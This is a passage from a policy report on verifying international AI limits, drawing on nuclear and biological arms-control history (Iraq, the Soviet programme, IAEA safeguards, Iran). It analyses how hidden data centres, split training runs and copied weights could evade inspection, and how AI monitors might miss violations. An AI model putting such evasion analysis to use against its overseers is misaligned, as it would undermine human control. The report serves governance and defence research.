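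The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team that could search the occupied country freely, reported in 2004 that the inspectors had been right. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from munitions left over from before then.

Iraq had made itself hard to believe by secretly destroying many of its banned weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and few records kept. Twelve years later, it could not show what had happened to thousands of litres of anthrax it had produced. Inspectors called the anthrax "unaccounted for", meaning that they did not know what had happened to it, but several governments took the phrase to mean that Iraq still had it.

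The governments also started from different beliefs. Suppose one government is 90 per cent sure of a hidden programme and another is 30 per cent sure, and both think the inspections had a 70 per cent chance of finding it. After a clean result, the first should still be 73 per cent sure and the second only 11 per cent. If the first government thinks Iraq hides things so well that the inspections had only a 20 per cent chance, it should remain 88 per cent sure. Neither has made a mistake in its reasoning. They could narrow the gap only by agreeing on how good the inspections were, for instance by testing the inspectors beforehand on sites hidden for that purpose.

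An AI developer that agreed to delete a dangerous model would find it even harder to prove it had done so than Iraq found it to prove that it had destroyed its banned weapons. Inspectors could watch the developer destroy every drive in the building, but they could not know whether anyone had copied the weights first.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty, but shortly before the treaty came into force, it began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

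In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory, but outside scientists disagreed for years about the meat explanation, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior insider from the Soviet biological weapons programme to reach the West, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

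Tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet programme. The earlier example of a secret AI project assumed that each person who knew about it had a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, but the Soviet case shows that this figure can be far too high. If only 1,000 Soviet staff understood what the work was for, one senior defection in about 16 years means one for every 16,000 person-years. At that rate, a project known to 500 people would have about a 3 per cent chance of exposure each year, compared with 99 per cent at the rate assumed earlier.

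Biological weapons also resemble AI models in a way that nuclear weapons do not, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample. Counting the stock therefore proves little. The equipment is also much the same as in a vaccine factory.

### How the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA set out to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997, its member states agreed on a model for an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 1999, the agency drew its first "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful use. It relies on several kinds of evidence:

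1. **Declarations.** The country reports its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities. Under the Additional Protocol, it also reports uranium mines, related research and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges.
2. **Material accounting.** Inspectors count, weigh and measure the material, using random samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched it since the last visit.
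3. **Environmental samples.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories look for particles of nuclear material that the country has not explained.
4. **Satellite images and public information.** The agency buys commercial images and collects news, scientific papers and trade data.
5. **Short-notice access.** With 24 hours' warning, inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. A country that cannot grant access must try to satisfy them in some other way.

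The agency then judges the country as a whole. Its analysts work out every plausible route to enough material for one bomb, such as diverting spent fuel and processing it at a secret plant. They compare what the country reports with what inspectors and outside sources have found. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA says it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if it finds no indication of declared material being diverted from peaceful use, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

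"No indications" is a weaker and more accurate phrase than "absence". The agency gives no probability that it would have found a secret site. According to Baker, it searches for undeclared sites less thoroughly than it checks declared ones, and tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable. The Additional Protocol is almost untested, because Baker found only one country, Iran, that probably pursued a weapon while applying it. Inspectors discovered undeclared activities there, but it is unclear how long that took.

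For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries, the same number as for 2024, and was still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU (2026) statement to the agency's board. Those 75 were about two fifths of the 182 countries that the IAEA counted as having comprehensive agreements in 2024. The agency may be unable to draw the conclusion for reasons outside a country's control, as in Ukraine, where inspectors could not check some of the material.

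The IAEA's verification work is fairly cheap. Baker puts its verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, which would buy about 3,600 H100 chips at the prices Rahman uses. In 2025, the agency carried out almost 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, took almost 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and ran almost 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

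### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's goals for declared material specify an amount and a deadline. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what could be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline, or timeliness goal, depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
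|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

*The IAEA's detection goals. The agency may allow itself longer in countries that hold the broader conclusion.*

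The IAEA planned its samples to have either a 90 per cent ("high") or a 20 per cent ("low") probability of detection, usually with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent, according to the 2001 edition of its glossary. Critics cited by Baker think the agency's "significant quantities", the amounts of nuclear material it treats as enough for a bomb, are two to eight times too large. The deadlines for detecting a diversion are also loose, since a country could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days and still have weeks before the next check.

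AI verifiers could set goals in the same form. If the significant quantity were 5,000 H100s, which could cross the EU's training threshold in about two months, checking the chips monthly would be frequent enough. But it would be too slow to catch someone copying a finished model. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about ten hours to download over an ordinary connection and could be running soon afterwards.

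### When inspectors lose access

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

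Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). This stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured it and knew where it was, but their knowledge went out of date within weeks once they could not return.

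The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2026 and voted in September to report it to the Security Council. China and Russia opposed the move and can each veto action by the council, so it is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The return of UN sanctions in 2025 had not persuaded Iran to readmit the inspectors, and Iran now offers inspections only as part of a wider deal. Verification worked to the extent that everyone knows what the agency cannot check, but deterrence also requires a penalty, and the other governments cannot agree on one.

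### Chips compared with uranium

AI chips are reasonably similar to nuclear material in some respects. Few companies can make the best ones, inspectors can count them because they are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Baker therefore limits the comparison to chips and accepts that algorithms and data are harder to track. The comparison is much weaker once a model exists.

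| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more | Needs large, specialised plants | Needs one of a few manufacturers | Needs one copy and a drive |
| Measuring the stock | By weight and radiation | By counting | Only by trusting a list of copies |
| Traces after removal | Particles that can last for years | Empty racks and power lines | None at the site |
| Amount that matters | Fixed by physics | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |

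*How well the nuclear comparison fits AI.*

Environmental sampling has no equivalent for software. Iran had cleaned up three sites, but inspectors still found uranium particles there that it could not convincingly explain. The IAEA (2025) concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. If somebody removed the drives from a server room, a swipe sample from the room could not show that a powerful model had run there.

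The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb also stays constant. The IAEA's estimates of that amount, which it calls significant quantities, were the same in 2022 as in 2001, while a compute threshold for AI may need lowering every couple of years.

Chips have many more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium does. Countries rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so a hidden plant is strong evidence of a weapons programme. But a company might hide a data centre to protect a trade secret. A law requiring registration would make an undeclared data centre more suspicious, but finding one would still not show what its chips were being used for.

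Even counting chips has gone badly so far. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smugglers had taken about 130 significant quantities of chips into China by the end of 2025, if one significant quantity is 5,000 H100s. Governments never tracked chips the way they track plutonium, so the estimate is better evidence of how many chips are already unaccounted for than of how well a proper registry would work.

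### What carries over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. Of those three, the most feasible was a public database of news, patents, shipping records and other open information about AI. The IAEA's version updates twice a day, and analysts check what its software collects. Voluntary reporting by developers was the next most feasible. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre was the least feasible, because an authority would need the power to demand it.

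These ratings measure how easy each tool is to set up, not how well it would catch a violator. A developer with a secret model could stay out of the news and leave the model out of a voluntary report. The inventory would be the hardest of the three to evade, if inspectors could check it. The easy tools are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with the inventory, and Krawec considers this cross-checking the reason the IAEA's system works.

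Declarations can help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents listed a different purpose, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the agency later judged was very likely a secret reactor. An AI company that had to account for every chip and every month of heavy use would likewise struggle to keep a false declaration consistent with its suppliers' invoices and its electricity bills.

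Baker's main advice is to start with a limited system that can grow. The strongest nuclear checks all followed weaker ones, and governments accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But the NPT's early agreements were hard to improve, because each country had to accept the Additional Protocol separately. At the end of 2024, 27 years after the agency adopted the model text, 45 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements did not have a protocol in force. An AI agreement would probably fall behind the technology if every member had to consent each time the compute threshold was lowered, so it would have to give the verifier the power to lower the threshold from the start.

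## Expert judgement: can it be done, and should it be tried

No government has yet tried to verify an international limit on AI, so whether verification would work is a matter of judgement. Specialists disagree about this, but less than their conclusions suggest.

### Possible, if governments try

Optimists think the main thing missing is effort. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still judged that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run the confidential analysis. They were less hopeful about mobile devices, such as weapons that use AI, where they expected severe political obstacles.

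Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large-scale computing, provided that engineers solve the many problems the paper lists. They suggest that a disaster or a near miss could create the political will, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear arms control.

The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 16-chip registration limit, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI, while people kept the safe applications they already have. Scher and his co-authors admit that the political will for this does not exist. American and Chinese officials are due to hold talks on AI safety following a summit in May 2026. China announced the talks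 as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

The three reports are not independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote two of them and Aaron Scher co-wrote two. Their shared claim is also hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on lack of effort. The timetable is easier to test. Harack's group published in July 2025, and in 2026 the traffic recorder described earlier was still a design.

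### A point of control that is weakening

Sceptics reply that chips are losing their value as a means of control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons: smugglers evade the controls, developers keep getting more out of each chip, and putting AI to wide use now matters as much as building the best model. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for compute thresholds to work as governments had designed them.

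A country can also use chips located abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was training AI on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

Chatham House is criticising export controls, though, which a rival has every reason to evade, not inspections that the rival has agreed to. It even recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers, along with checks on cloud customers and limits on what people can ask a model to do. It predicts that any control used on its own will fail.

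*How to Catch a GPU* is more specific about what would fail first. Its authors divide the verifier's work into preventing misuse of known chips, tracking new ones, and finding those that are already hidden. They expect the first two to survive a falling compute threshold, because inspectors can monitor chips individually and only a handful of factories make them. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites shrink:

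- A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres.
- A site with 1,000 can use the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and nobody was trying to hide the sites. According to the paper, even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it. Rules based on chips therefore seem likely to become ineffective gradually, starting with the search for hidden sites.

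### Preparing for powerful AI instead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points that can fail. They would rather put effort into resilience, which means strengthening defences so that society can cope with misuse and accidents. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

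Resilience has the advantage that nobody has to find the AI. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects against a stolen model, a secret state project and an escaped agent. But resilience works only where a defence exists and people use it in time. Hugging Face's staff failed to act on their own alarms in time. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a software repair would be for a company whose directors approve whatever an AI recommends.

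Baker and colleagues agree with part of this. They think it is probably not viable to keep a given ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely, so societies will eventually need defences. In their view, verification gives defenders time to study the newest abilities and put them to use before they spread. At present it would not give them much time, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. An agreement would also have to restrict the publication of weights or slow the growth of computing power.

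### Spies and saboteurs

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a balance that might emerge without a treaty, in which a state holds back from a bid for dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence, but deny that they are calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up in this situation by default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres.

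According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one type of sabotage could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The published version leaves out the details, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

The threat of sabotage works only if the rival finds the project in time. At the speed assumed throughout this report, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Once the owner has copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the site achieves little. Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires the same search for hidden sites as a treaty, but without the declarations and inspections that would make the search easier. Such deterrence also gives every state a reason to hide its data centres.

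### What the numbers are worth

Surveys of expert opinion on the chance of detection are hard to find. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, but asked them to point out errors and omissions or to answer technical questions. Most available figures come from models.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a violator who splits a training run among many American sites and hides each part behind the electricity meter of a larger business. If each part has 16 chips, the run needs about 130 hiding places, and roughly 235,000 sites use enough electricity to conceal one. The study finds that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one part. The formula for random checks gives a similar figure. With 130 hidden parts among 235,000 sites, inspectors would need about 5,400 visits for the same chance,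 or 2,700 a year if the run takes two years.

This helps the verifier, because spreading out a training run gives inspectors more places to find it. The estimate assumes that there are 130 such sites and that an inspector who visits one always recognises the chips. Somebody who only wants to run a stolen model could do it with one group of 16 chips, and inspectors would then have to visit about 223,000 of the 235,000 sites to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding it.

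### Watching everyone

Ruling out a single hidden server would mean looking inside nearly every building. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when a society might need surveillance on that scale. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it. They could not have removed such common materials, and punishment would not have deterred people willing to die.

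Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and at making states cooperate. The general remedy he identifies for dangers that any individual could cause is to watch everyone. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

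False alarms would be a serious problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. A system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning people at that ratio.

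Critics think the remedy could be as bad as the danger. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what threatens humanity. They fear that a global security elite would act in humanity's name while serving already powerful states. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression makes some people want to destroy everything, so mass surveillance could create more of them. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in the Cultural Revolution, but a fictional example can't show how large the effect is. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

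Bostrom concedes much of this, accepting that a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion and that even keeping one on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". But he argues that such a system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery may give only days of warning, and that a system people design carefully in calm times may be less oppressive than one they build in a panic. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the surveillance would be worth it.

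The argument justifies searching homes for AI only if a system small enough to run in a home could devastate a civilisation and no defence would stop it. One server can probably do the work of a small company's staff, which is far less than devastating a civilisation would take. Better algorithms will narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

### Watching the largest computers only

Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier would check only organisations that control thousands of high-end AI chips, and would learn as little as possible about them.

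A proposal by Cankaya, which *If you can't trust then verify* explains for general readers, shows how a check could reveal only compliance. It describes the last step of the traffic recorder, in which randomly chosen work is re-run. This happens in a sealed room inside the data centre, on two computers, one belonging to each side. The verifier's computer can examine the data in any way, but only a signed message leaves the room, with two results: whether the answer was permitted and whether the calculation gave the same result.

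If the two sides disagree, a third computer belonging to a neutral party could examine the same data. The design is at an early stage, and it suits inference better than training, which does not divide neatly into questions and answers.

When n random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 equally busy chips, that is the work of 30 chips, or nearly four servers, each able to run a leading model.

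Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that the checks can stay so narrow. Even summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A state that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

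Exempting small computers also leaves small-scale research unrestricted, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban some research as well. Scher has since listed 28 kinds of mechanism for verifying such a ban, and suggests that the ban might cover methods of training AI across many sites, because these would endanger the verification system. Checking what tens of thousands of researchers are working on is much less intrusive than filming eight billion people, but it means monitoring people as well as buildings.

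### Who checks the verifier

A body that could inspect all large data centres, and perhaps switch them off, would be very powerful. It would also belong to the society it was checking, so the claim that no member has become a powerful AI has to cover that body too.

Most proposals try to divide the verifier's power. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly where the same device can both monitor and disable a chip. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before a surveillance system can operate, and showing each official only what they need to see. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what the verifier has collected, kept and passed on. These safeguards do much less to protect against a verifier that misses a violation than against one that exceeds its powers.

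AI would probably do much of the monitoring, because Cankaya's scheme involves thousands of audits a day. Baker and colleagues note that AI inspectors would cause fewer confidentiality problems than human ones, presumably because both sides could delete the AI afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember what he saw. But the verifier would then have to show that its own AI was reliable, which would involve all the same difficulties of testing models.

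Planted violations would help here as well. Each side could also use its own monitoring model, so that a violation had to get past both. This would help much less if both models missed the same kinds of violation, which is likely if they were trained on much the same text. A weaker model would be less dangerous but easier to fool. Whichever model the verifier chose, people would have to repeat some of its audits by hand.

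The problem is worst in the Panopticon. Only AI could interpret recordings of everyone on Earth, so the society would have to let an AI watch every room to make sure that nobody was hiding a powerful AI.

### Facts and values

Part of this disagreement is about facts, and research could narrow it. If dangerous abilities will need at least 10,000 chips for the next decade, the optimists have time to build their system. If a single server will soon be enough, checking large data centres will miss most of the danger, and society will have to choose between resilience and much more intrusive surveillance. It also matters whether an early lead in AI would last because, as Daley points out, a state that expects permanent dominance has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals.

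Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that universal surveillance would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but would carry a 4 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny. People should then support the surveillance if they think the tyranny would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, but oppose it if they think the two are equally bad.

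Governments faced a similar choice in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could explain how often an underground test might be mistaken for an earthquake, but could not tell a government how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

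Daley warns that people can also present an objection of principle as a technical one. Opponents of the test ban emphasised that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions, and the opponents chose those most favourable to a cheat. Daley therefore wants rival states to test AI monitoring methods together before they commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades.
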